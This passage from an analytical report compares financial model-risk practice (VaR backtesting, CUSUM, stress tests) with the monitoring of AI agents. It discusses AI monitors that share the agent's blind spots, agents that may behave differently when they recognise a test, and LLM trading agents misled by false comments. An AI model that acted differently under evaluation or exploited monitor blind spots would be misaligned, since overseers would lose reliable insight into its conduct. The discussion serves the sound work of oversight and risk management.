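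Switching off this model was also an easier decision than switching off a good one would have been, because the hospital had less to lose. In data from 2018–2019, the model had missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart and lung institute.

### The Treasury trades of March 2020

Hedge funds also lost heavily on US government bonds in March 2020. They had bought Treasury bonds, mostly with borrowed money, and sold futures contracts on the same bonds at slightly higher prices. Like LTCM, they were betting that two prices would converge, which these must do when the contract expires. Then investors of all kinds sold Treasuries to raise cash. The gap widened, the funds had to post more collateral, and many sold their bonds when dealers could not absorb them. The Federal Reserve ended the episode by buying enormous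 amounts of Treasuries.

These funds' share of the selling is disputed, since foreign governments and ordinary bond funds also sold large amounts. But the funds' basic forecast was correct, and a fund that could have kept its positions would have profited. They failed because they had borrowed and too many holders were selling at once, so more recent training data would not have helped them much.

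We can separate the two kinds of failure by asking whether a model would have failed if nobody else had used a similar one. The sepsis model would have failed anyway, and so would a credit model that treated payment holidays as good repayment behaviour.

### Why retraining was slow to help

Replacing old data takes time because the outcomes have to happen first. A model that predicts default within a year needs loans that are at least a year old. When the Bank of England ran its survey in August 2020, no lender had a full year of results for any loan made during the pandemic. Zillow had to wait months to resell a home. Sepsis appears within days, but in April 2020 the hospital had only a few weeks of data from COVID-19 patients.

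With so little data, the modeller has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose a lender blends its old estimate of the default rate with a new one, giving weight w to the new one. Let d be the amount by which the true rate has moved, and s the standard error of the new estimate. If the old estimate was accurate for the old conditions, then

expected squared error = (1 − w)²d² + w²s²

which is smallest at

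w = d²/(d² + s²)

If the new estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the best weight is 0.5 when the true rate has moved by 2 points and 0.9 when it has moved by 6. But the lender is still trying to estimate the size of the move, d, so it doesn't know which weight is best. If it chooses 0.9 and the old conditions then return, its estimate will on average be 5.4 points off in the other direction, which is roughly how Renaissance's hedges went wrong.

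Temporary policies made much of the data from the pandemic misleading. When governments support wages and lenders suspend repayments, unemployment can rise without a matching rise in defaults. A model retrained on data from those months could learn that losing a job barely affects the risk of default, and would then underestimate defaults in the next recession if that support is missing.

In the summer of 2020, modellers also had no earlier example to show whether the old regime would return. Ang and Timmermann's distinction between recurring regimes and permanent breaks is clear in theory, but modellers could not tell which this was. Those who kept the old model were assuming a quick return to normal, and those who retrained were assuming the opposite.

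For most causes of drift, Finlayson and colleagues recommend retraining or recalibrating the model. For new diseases and other unexpected events, they also recommend deactivating it temporarily. Deactivation works where there is something to fall back on. The hospital had nurses and doctors, and Zillow had a profitable website. A bank can stop making new loans, but it still has to estimate the losses on those it has already made.

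### Are general models less exposed?

The models in these cases had narrow inputs, but an AI agent built on a large general model can read text. If a lender announces payment holidays, an agent that finds the announcement can work out that a clean repayment record is now weaker evidence that a borrower can repay, without waiting a year for defaults. The agent's training data also include accounts of earlier epidemics and financial crises. A firm can correct the agent with a paragraph of instructions, if someone has noticed what needs correcting.

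Tests on events that happened after training ended give this some support. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually tests models on events that have not happened yet. In its October 2025 results, the best models did better than members of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The gap between the best models and superforecasters had been narrowing, and newer models may have closed it.

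*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) asked models to predict the answers to questions generated from each day's news. Accuracy declined as the events moved further beyond the training data. Giving the models news articles could improve their accuracy, but the decline persisted. Today's models are much stronger than the ones tested, so the size of the decline is out of date. The result is still evidence that access to recent news doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent has to realize that its knowledge is old before it will look for the right article, and then has to give the article more weight than what it learned in training.

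*Profit Mirage* (2025), by Li, Zeng and colleagues, found that trading agents built on language models had impressive backtested returns, but that these faded once the test period passed the end of the model's training data. Before that point, the training data included what happened next. Designers can test a conventional trading rule on years they left out when building it, but a general model's training data probably covers all of those years. A firm therefore can't learn much about how its agent would cope with another March 2020 by testing it on the first one.

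## Detecting that a model has stopped working

The Michigan hospital learned of its model's failure from nurses, and Zillow learned of its own when it could not resell houses at a profit. Banks have more formal methods. Regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need for their trading. A model that understated a bank's risks would save it money, so regulators require banks to check their models against actual results.

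### Counting exceptions

Each day, a bank compares its actual result with its model's value-at-risk (VaR) figure, which losses should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A day when the loss does exceed it is called an exception, and a correct model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, based this test on checks that many banks already ran. Its *Internal models approach* uses the yearly count of exceptions to place a model in a green, amber (often called yellow) or red zone. The bank's capital requirement is roughly its measured risk times a multiplier that rises with the count.

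If exceptions are independent and each day has probability p of one, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

A correct model has a 1% chance of an exception, a loss that exceeds VaR, on any given day (p = 0.01). It has four or fewer exceptions in 89.2% of years and five or more in the other 10.8%. A model with 97% coverage has exceptions on 3 days in 100, three times as many as it should, but still has fewer than five in 12.8% of years. The probabilities in the table come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

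| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance at 98% coverage | Chance at 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

Moving the first threshold from five to seven would cut false alarms to 1.4%, but the model with 97% coverage would then go undetected in 37.5% of years. No single threshold keeps both errors low, so the Committee has a middle zone where the supervisor asks for more information. The multipliers come from a rough calculation. For example, five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and on a bell curve the 1-in-100 loss is about 1.13 times the 1-in-50 loss, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to about 1.70.

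Banks count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using what the previous evening's positions would have earned without any trading that day. They report the higher count and must explain every exception. If a bank cannot calculate its result or its VaR for a day, that day also counts as an exception, so the bank cannot lower its count by losing data.

The number of VaR exceptions doesn't reflect how large the losses were or how close together they came. For Khandani and Lo's trading rule, a 1-in-100 VaR based on the rule's average and standard deviation in 2006 would have set the limit at a loss of 1.06% a day. The rule lost more than that on 7, 8 and 9 August 2007. Three exceptions in a year is well inside the green zone, but by then a fund using the rule with 8 to 1 leverage would have lost about a quarter of its capital.

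### Adding up the shortfalls

An ordinary day adds nothing to the count of exceptions, even if it was slightly disappointing, so the count wastes most of the data. The cumulative-sum rule, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection, uses every day. It keeps a running total S:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

Here x is the day's shortfall, the expected result minus the actual one, measured in standard deviations. The rule subtracts an allowance k each day so that ordinary bad luck tends to cancel out, and it keeps the total S from dropping below zero. It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

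If the edge of Khandani and Lo's rule vanished, the average shortfall would go from zero to 0.29 standard deviations on the 2006 figures. The usual choice for k is half of the change one wants to detect, or 0.144 here. With daily results on a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay in noticing that the edge has gone |
|---|---|---|
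| 5 | 76 trading days | 23 trading days |
| 10 | 500 trading days (two years) | 54 trading days |
| 15 | 2,400 trading days (nearly ten years) | 88 trading days |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 15 makes false alarms about thirty times rarer, but detection takes almost four times longer. At a threshold that gives one false alarm every two years for a single signal, a fund running a hundred unrelated signals would get one about every week.

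The figures also hold only if the daily swings stay the same size. If the swings doubled and the edge survived, the rule with a threshold of 10 would raise an alarm about every 52 trading days. A manager might well want to know that the swings had doubled, but would probably conclude wrongly that the edge had disappeared.

In August 2007 the running total, starting from zero on Monday evening, would have reached 2.4 on Tuesday, 8.0 on Wednesday and 13.6 on Thursday. A threshold of 5 would have triggered an alarm on Wednesday evening, and a threshold of 10 on Thursday evening, just before the recovery. Either alarm would have correctly detected a change, but a signal that has stopped working and a crowd of forced sellers produce the same shortfalls. Selling is the right response when the signal has stopped working, but it was expensive in August 2007, when the cause was forced selling.

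### Recognizing a regime

A regime-switching model tries to identify what has changed. It contains a description of each possible regime, and after every new result it recalculates how probable each regime is. In Ang and Timmermann's illustration, results average 1 with a standard deviation of 1 in the good regime, and −2 with a standard deviation of 2 in the bad one. Suppose the bad regime has a probability of 5% before the next result, y. Afterwards,

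probability of the bad regime = 0.05 × B(y) / [0.05 × B(y) + 0.95 × G(y)]

where B(y) and G(y) are the heights of the two bell curves at y. A result of −2 is 45 times as likely in the bad regime as in the good one, so the probability jumps from 5% to 70%. If each regime has a 95% chance of continuing into the next period, a second −2 takes it to 99%.

That is much faster than the weeks in the last table, partly because the regimes in this example are unusually far apart and partly because the model is given a description of the bad regime in advance. The modeller has to estimate that description from past data, so the model can only recognize regimes that have already occurred or that somebody has written in by hand.

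A regime-switching model matches even unfamiliar conditions to the nearest regime it has, because the probabilities of the known regimes must add up to one. A result of +10 would be far better than either regime normally produces. The model would still be almost certain that it came from the bad regime, because that regime's results are more spread out, and would forecast a loss for the next period. Payment holidays could have caused a similar mistake in 2020. A credit model with one regime for expansions and another for recessions would have given a high probability to an expansion because the data showed very few missed payments.

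A partial remedy is to check how likely the latest results are under each known regime. If they are very unlikely under all of them, the modeller learns that something new is happening, but not how to respond.

### Asking what would be fatal

Stress tests calculate the loss from a chosen event, regardless of how probable the event is. The market-neutral fund has $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions. If the stocks it owns fall by 5% and the ones it has sold short rise by 5%, it loses $10 million. At 8 to 1, its remaining $15 million supports only $120 million of positions, so it has to close $80 million of positions quickly. The fund's VaR of $1.1 million doesn't show the size of this loss or the forced trading that follows.

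A stress test identifies the changes that would be fatal, which helps managers decide how much to borrow and what to watch, but it doesn't detect a failure in progress. Unlike a regime-switching model, it can cover something that has never happened, if somebody thinks of it. LTCM's partners had prepared for Italy to default, but not for so many investors with the same trades to exit them at once. In a reverse stress test, managers start from the firm's failure and look for events that could cause it, so they rely a little less on their list of past disasters.

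A test of one firm also tends to ignore what other firms do. The $80 million sale would be manageable if the fund were the only seller. If similar funds were selling too, the losses from the scenario's 5% move would be only the first round.

### March 2020: the same alarm at many banks

When markets fell in March 2020, losses exceeded VaR many times, and at many banks on the same days, according to a note for the US central bank by Iercosan, Inanoglu and Lynch (2021). They conclude that, without intervention, these exceptions would have raised the multiplier and pushed up capital requirements, which had already risen sharply because measured risk was higher.

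Suppose a bank has no spare capital and its measured risk per dollar of positions doubles. It must sell half its positions to bring its capital requirement back to the old level. The rules then in force also raised the multiplier from 3 in the green zone to 4 in the red zone, so if exceptions moved the bank from green to red, it would have to sell 62.5% of its positions in total. Real banks had spare capital, and the rules used an average of VaR over about three months, so the effect would have been slower and smaller. But it would have hit many banks at once, in a market already short of buyers.

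Regulators in several countries suspended the automatic increase or softened it:

- Britain acted on 30 March. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the higher multiplier. They did so by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models left out, according to the Bank of England's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), which ended the arrangement from 30 September.
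- In the United States, certain banks could keep the multiplier they had on 31 December 2019, as regreport.info's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020) reports.
- The ECB (2020), the euro area's central bank and bank supervisor, reduced its requirement on 16 April, partly so that banks would go on buying and selling for their clients.

The multiplier makes sense for a single bank with a bad model. That bank should hold more capital or take less risk, and its selling will hardly move prices. In March 2020 the models failed because the market changed for every bank, and the penalty gave them all a reason to sell at the same time. An alarm that many firms share can therefore force selling that worsens everyone's losses. Danielsson and Shin had described this danger for VaR limits, and the trading firms' automatic pauses in May 2010 did similar damage by removing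 buyers.

Nobody can measure how much selling the suspension prevented. It also weakened the penalty for a poor model in the weeks when models were performing worst. The Federal Reserve (2021) note treats this as a trade-off between punishing bad models and avoiding a deeper crisis, and a regulator cannot settle it from an exception count alone. A bank has to find out why each exception occurred, and there may not be time to do that while the market is falling.

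### Who can withdraw a model

In banking, decisions like the Michigan hospital's to turn off its sepsis alerts fall under a discipline called model risk management. The current US text is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011.

The central idea is "effective challenge", a critical review by people who understand the model, did not build it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, then keep comparing its results with real outcomes. They also keep an inventory of their models. The guidance also covers risks that build up across models, such as when several depend on the same data or assumptions, and it applies to models bought from vendors, even when the code is secret.

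The guidance is not compulsory. A supervisor will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but may do so if the bank's poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. When a model has deteriorated, the guidance suggests manually correcting its output, adjusting the model or redeveloping it.

Under Basel's capital rules, a supervisor can forbid a bank to use a failing model for its capital calculation, and any trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must switch to a standard formula. The formula is cruder than a good model, but it lets the bank keep calculating its capital, so a supervisor can realistically threaten to withdraw the model.

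Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Since May 2024 it has applied to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover how banks should identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them independently, and respond when one underperforms, for example by restricting its use.

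The American guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is one of the three regulators behind the guidance. In its own version, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would ask for information on how banks use such systems.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) issued a framework for its bank examiners that uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. The framework suggests grading an agent by its authority and the consequences of its failure, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework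 for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements. It does suggest that a bank could record, before deployment, what an agent may do and what circumstances would call for suspending it.

### Scoring an agent's work

A bank can count exceptions because a trading desk has a profit or loss every evening. An agent that answers customers or edits software has no such figure. Somebody has to judge whether each task went well, and for some tasks that won't be clear for months, as happened with loans in 2020.

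Where results take little effort to judge, though, agents are easier to monitor than trading desks. A bank needs a year to collect 250 daily results, while a busy agent may finish 250 tasks in a morning. If a firm expects 1% of tasks to fail and reviews 250 chosen at random, the probabilities in the Basel table apply unchanged. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the sample would contain five or more failures about seven times in eight, and the firm could detect the change the same day.

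Rare failures are hard to detect. To be 95% confident that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a firm must check about 30,000 tasks and find no case at all. Few firms will pay people to do that, so they use automatic monitors, which involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed failures as the cumulative-sum rule. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, so reviewers may well stop reading them carefully.

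Counting failures also tells us little when they are very different from one another. Two trading losses differ only in size, but an agent may delete a database one day and send a customer's file to the wrong person the next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proposes estimating an agent's expected harm the way banks estimate loan losses, by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. Banks can also hold more capital to cover losses from a poor model. The paper says agents have no equivalent, which seems right for irreversible harm, since no reserve can restore a customer's privacy.

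Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarize it, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A firm can have good figures for average performance and know almost nothing about the rare events. It would do well to copy Basel's treatment of missing data and count an important task as a failure if nobody can establish whether it went well. Otherwise the agent will look most reliable in the areas that people rarely check.

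### When the vendor changes the model

Change detection needs a stable baseline. A firm could run a cumulative sum on how often staff correct an agent, how many of its tool calls fail or how long its tasks take. But most firms rent the underlying model, and its vendor may replace it. At a meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology companies and universities discussed how little control firms have over such updates, which often come at short notice. They also identified the updates as a possible source of correlated risk, since one change reaches many customers. (The minutes record members' views and are not the Bank's policy.)

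After an update, the old baseline may no longer apply. Suppose a firm tracks one figure a day and its rule takes 54 days on average to detect a modest decline. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, a decline that begins with an update will go undetected, on average, for over half the model's working life. Hourly data would shorten the delay if the agent does enough work to supply them.

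Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe a hypothetical hedge fund that uses a vendor's language model to trade on news. An upgrade changes the pattern of the fund's returns without setting off any alarm, because the data feed, the language model and the step that builds the portfolio all still work when checked separately. They argue that model risk rules assume a model behaves the same way between reviews, and that this assumption fails for agents that keep learning or whose parts keep changing.

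They propose monitoring how a system's decisions vary with the resulting costs, and comparing this with the level at the last validation. This does not require access to the model's inner workings, which is an advantage for a firm that rents its model. But it requires a known cost for each decision, which raises the problem of scoring again, and so far they have demonstrated it only on synthetic data.

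Firms using AI agents can run the old and new versions of a model on a fixed set of test tasks, whereas traders cannot rerun August 2007 with a different portfolio. Small declines are still hard to detect. A drop in the success rate from 95% to 93% on 500 tasks means ten more failures, which is not much more than chance could produce. An update can also leave the success rate unchanged but cause failures on different tasks, perhaps more important ones.

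The inventory also has to be more detailed. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the documents it retrieves, so a firm that records only the model's name will miss many important changes. The Bank of England's consortium has discussed how SS1/23 applies to prompts and retrieval layers as well as to models.

Stress testing carries over best to AI agents. Before deployment, a firm can put an agent through thousands of simulated emergencies at little cost, including ones that have never happened, such as a tool that returns false data or a sudden payment holiday. The simulation has to resemble real work closely enough that the agent behaves as it would in practice, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. The results also apply only to the version tested.

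Regime-switching models transfer least well to AI agents. The equivalent for agents is a monitor that sorts behaviour into known types of failure. Like a regime-switching model, it works poorly on types it was not built to recognise.

### A monitor that makes the same mistakes

People cannot read everything an agent does, so firms often use a second AI model to monitor the first. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses a tenth of those errors. Then one task in a thousand has an uncaught error. Now suppose that half the agent's errors come from misunderstandings that the monitor shares, and that it misses all of those. If it still misses a tenth of the rest, it misses 55% of errors overall, or 5.5 tasks in a thousand. A firm that tested the monitor only on obvious, deliberately planted errors would still estimate one in a thousand.

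Effective challenge at a bank requires reviewers who are independent of the people who built the model. A monitor from the same vendor as the agent, or built on the same underlying model, is only formally independent. A different vendor should help, but how much depends on whether the two models err on the same tasks.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity. Interpretability research tries to use this activity to work out what a neural network is computing, so a monitor based on it could in principle catch an error that looks fine in the agent's written output. Most firms could not run such a monitor themselves, because customers who rent a model normally cannot see its internal activity and have to rely on the vendor to monitor it.

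There is little evidence on what firms do in practice. In Aldridge and Krawciw's survey, 88% of finance professionals said their firm had no working governance framework for agentic AI. The respondents chose to answer a poll on LinkedIn, so the figure is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Their count of regulatory filings is more reliable. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. The others may monitor their systems without describing a policy in the filing.

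Even good monitoring may come too late. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of monitoring lowers the risk of an irreversible disaster or removes the risk that agents share when they depend on the same underlying model. The result about irreversible harm assumes that review cannot stop the action in time. That is true when an agent can send a payment within a second and the monitor reads the log afterwards, but not when the agent must wait for approval, which they would class as prevention. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows where monitoring can fail but not how often.

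The shared risk is harder for a firm to deal with alone, because its records may show that its own agent failed on Tuesday, but not whether a hundred other firms' agents failed on the same kind of task that day.

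## Measuring crowding among funds and among AI agents

Hedge funds can't see their rivals' positions, but analysts have several ways to estimate how crowded a trade is. Researchers have recently begun to take similar measurements of AI models. They have a large advantage because they can put the same question to a hundred copies of a model and compare the answers, while analysts can't ask a hedge fund what it would sell in a crash.

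### What funds can learn about one another

The simplest measure is the overlap of two portfolios. For each stock, take the smaller of the two funds' portfolio weights, then add these up:

overlap = Σ min(weight in fund A, weight in fund B)

If fund A has 50% of its money in one stock, 30% in a second and 20% in a third, and fund B has 20%, 30% and 50% in the same three, the overlap is 20 + 30 + 20 = 70%.

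Outsiders can calculate overlap from public filings, with some difficulty. Large American investment managers must disclose every quarter which stocks they own, but they have 45 days to do so and can leave out their short positions. A market-neutral fund therefore reveals only half of its portfolio, and the worst losses of August 2007 began and ended between two filings. Overlap also misses funds that make the same bet with different stocks. A fund that owns one chip maker and a fund that owns another have no overlap, but both lose money when investors sell AI stocks.

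A second approach looks for crowding in prices, which are available at once. The analyst first removes the influences that everyone knows about:

stock's return = α + β × market's return + residual

A stock's residual is the part of its return that remains after the market's effect is removed. Further terms can remove the effects of industry, company size and other shared factors. Suppose two stocks respond equally to the market, and each company's own news adds as much variance as the market does. Their returns have a correlation of 0.5, but their residuals are uncorrelated. If the residuals of many unrelated companies start to move together, and the companies share little except that the same strategy would buy them all, trading by funds that follow that strategy is a likely cause.

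Lou and Polk applied this idea in *Comomentum* (2022) to momentum trading, which buys the stocks that have recently risen most and shorts those that have fallen most. They measured how strongly the residuals of those stocks were correlated. Momentum trading was profitable after periods of low correlation, but after periods of high correlation it tended to crash and its earlier gains reversed. A manager could use this measure to decide how much money to put into momentum, but not to predict the date of a crash.

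The third measure is the time it would take to get out:

days to sell = shares held / (daily trading volume × fraction of volume the sellers can supply)

Suppose thirty funds each own 1 million shares of a company. On a normal day, 2 million of its shares trade, and sellers can supply a fifth of that volume without moving the price much. One fund selling alone needs 2.5 days to sell its shares. If all thirty sell at once, they need 75 days, but each fund's own risk report will still show 2.5 days.

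*Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022) compares hedge funds' holdings with trading volume in this way. Funds with more exposure to crowded stocks lost more when the hedge-fund industry as a whole was in trouble, so crowding does seem to predict which funds will be hurt. But the volume figure comes from ordinary days and can mislead in a crisis, as it did in May 2010.

### Better for each firm, worse for both

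Funds crowd into a trade because it looks good to each of them. In a related pattern called algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off once they all adopt it, even if no price or other feedback connects their decisions.

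A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one person from three applicants, one of whom is excellent. The firms choose in random order, and the second firm takes its favourite of the remaining two. A screening algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. Each firm's own staff are slightly less accurate, at 50%, 25% and 25%, but the two firms' staff judge independently. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

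| | Other firm relies on its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm relies on its staff | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, one of them hires the excellent applicant 80% of the time, compared with 81.3% if both rely on their staff. When the shared ranking puts this applicant last, neither firm's staff makes a separate assessment.

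The loss is small here, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If the algorithm's probabilities were 70%, 15% and 15%, two firms using it would find the excellent applicant 85% of the time. Monoculture can therefore do harm, but whether it does depends on how accurate the shared model is and how independent the alternatives are.

### How often models are wrong together

The rate at which agents agree is a poor measure of monoculture, because accurate agents agree often just by both being right. Suppose two agents each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of questions and are both wrong on 0.25%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, they agree on 97.2% and are both wrong on 3.6%. The correlation raises agreement by less than seven percentage points but makes joint failures about fourteen times as common.

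Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation of errors directly in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an answer proves correct, and the price serves as the group's estimate. The experiment used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, which traded on 50 questions at a time. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number of independent bets, that makes them worth

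10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 1.4

independent forecasters, as the study reports. A thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4. In the experiment, markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all about as accurate as a single copy working alone.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so models trained on the same web pages are especially likely to make the same mistakes on it. The copies also had no private information to contribute, and pooling such information is the main purpose of a prediction market. Both are reasons not to apply the figure of 1.4 to agents that do different work with different data.

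More generally, Begin and colleagues found in the same study that copies of a model made more similar errors after preference training. In this step, which often comes last, developers show the model pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a firm choosing a single agent would want the later version. But ten copies of that version are worth only 1.3 independent forecasters, compared with 1.9 for the earlier one.

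Models from different companies can also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

I would not lean on that 0.77, to put it in a forecaster's terms, without asking what produces it.

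The three models' errors can be correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. For events that happen half the time, unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors with a correlation of 0.86. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also looked for signs that this bias had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared and found none, but the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

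### Does the correlation rise with capability?

Andrew Lo, who studied the August 2007 losses with Khandani, is also a co-author of the most ambitious study of crowding among AI traders. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) split each agent's trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + residual

The first part pushes the price towards the stock's true value. The second, the residual, is everything else, such as a response to recent trends or to the tone of the news. As with a fund's bets, independent residuals cancel out in a large group, but correlated ones do not. The method closely resembles Lou and Polk's but uses trades instead of returns.

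Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the mispricing, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part that the mispricing explained, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability had more highly correlated residuals, a relationship significant at about the 0.001 level for two measures of general capability, one based on exam questions and one on users' preferences. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. On average, a little under half of the residual variance was common to the models, so even a very large and varied group would be equivalent to only about two independent models.

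The significance levels overstate the evidence because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one erratic weak model can lower six correlations and create much of the slope. The study reports no adjustment for this overlap. By a rough calculation, a relationship of the same strength among seven independent points would have a p-value of about 0.09 with one capability measure and 0.05 with the other. A better test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often a slope this steep appears by chance.

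The finding about companies is weaker still, because it rests on only three pairs of models from the same company, too few to establish that the company doesn't matter. The study lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three such pairs.

The main result may also have a simpler explanation: weak models may answer more erratically, and random noise lowers a model's correlation with every other model. A residual is also not necessarily a mistake, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, since a sensible response to volatility would count as a residual too. The models were mostly small and cheap, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026. "Capability" is also loosely defined, since GPT-5.4 nano ranks second weakest by exam score but third strongest by users' preferences. The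 rise in correlation is plausible and fits what Begin and colleagues found about training, but seven models are too few to confirm it.

### Sound information and false information

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade a single stock in a simulated market. The stock's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and drops to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Each market contains copies of one model, mixed in varying proportions with traders who buy and sell at random. The agents see the price, its recent history and a noisy estimate of the true value.

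With this information, adding more agents kept the price closer to the true value for all three models tested. The agents' similar behaviour helped here because they were all correct. When agents did all the trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the strongest of the three on general benchmarks, did worst because it traded most cautiously on a given mispricing.

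In another version, every agent read eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high. The average gap grew with the share of agents in the market and reached five to seven times its level in a market of only random traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false.

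The size of this error partly reflects how far the false comments misstated the stock's value. An agent that simply believed them would value a stock worth 120 at about 94. Believing eight unanimous commentators is not obviously a failure of reasoning, and the study has no human traders for comparison. Each market also used only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the comments better. The paper's title joins two separate results, that more capable models are more alike and that agents who are alike can be wrong together, but no single experiment shows a market getting worse because its agents became more capable.

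### Herding in the strict sense

Hansen and Lee reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). (Lee also co-wrote the theoretical study of shared models with Nagaraj.) They had language models take part in a classic laboratory trading experiment that researchers had previously run with finance professionals. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Herding here means ignoring one's own hint to follow the crowd.

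The models herded less than the professionals and relied more on their private hints. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximize profit, as many firms would routinely tell a trading agent, the models could be led to herd in situations where following others was the best strategy.

The two studies are compatible because they concern different kinds of similarity. Hansen and Lee's traders have different hints, so an agent that trusts its own hint will often act differently from its neighbours. Ross and colleagues' agents all read the same comments, so they can respond identically without paying attention to one another. A low tendency to herd therefore does little to prevent crowding when all the agents get their information from the same source.

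Another experiment tested whether models can choose different answers from one another when they need to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. Some had only to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to differ from it. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

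| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

A crowded trade resembles the last task, since an investor does better by choosing something that others haven't. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same one. Models that reason at length before answering did better. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, compared with 93% for Gemma 3 27B, on which the instruction had little effect. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

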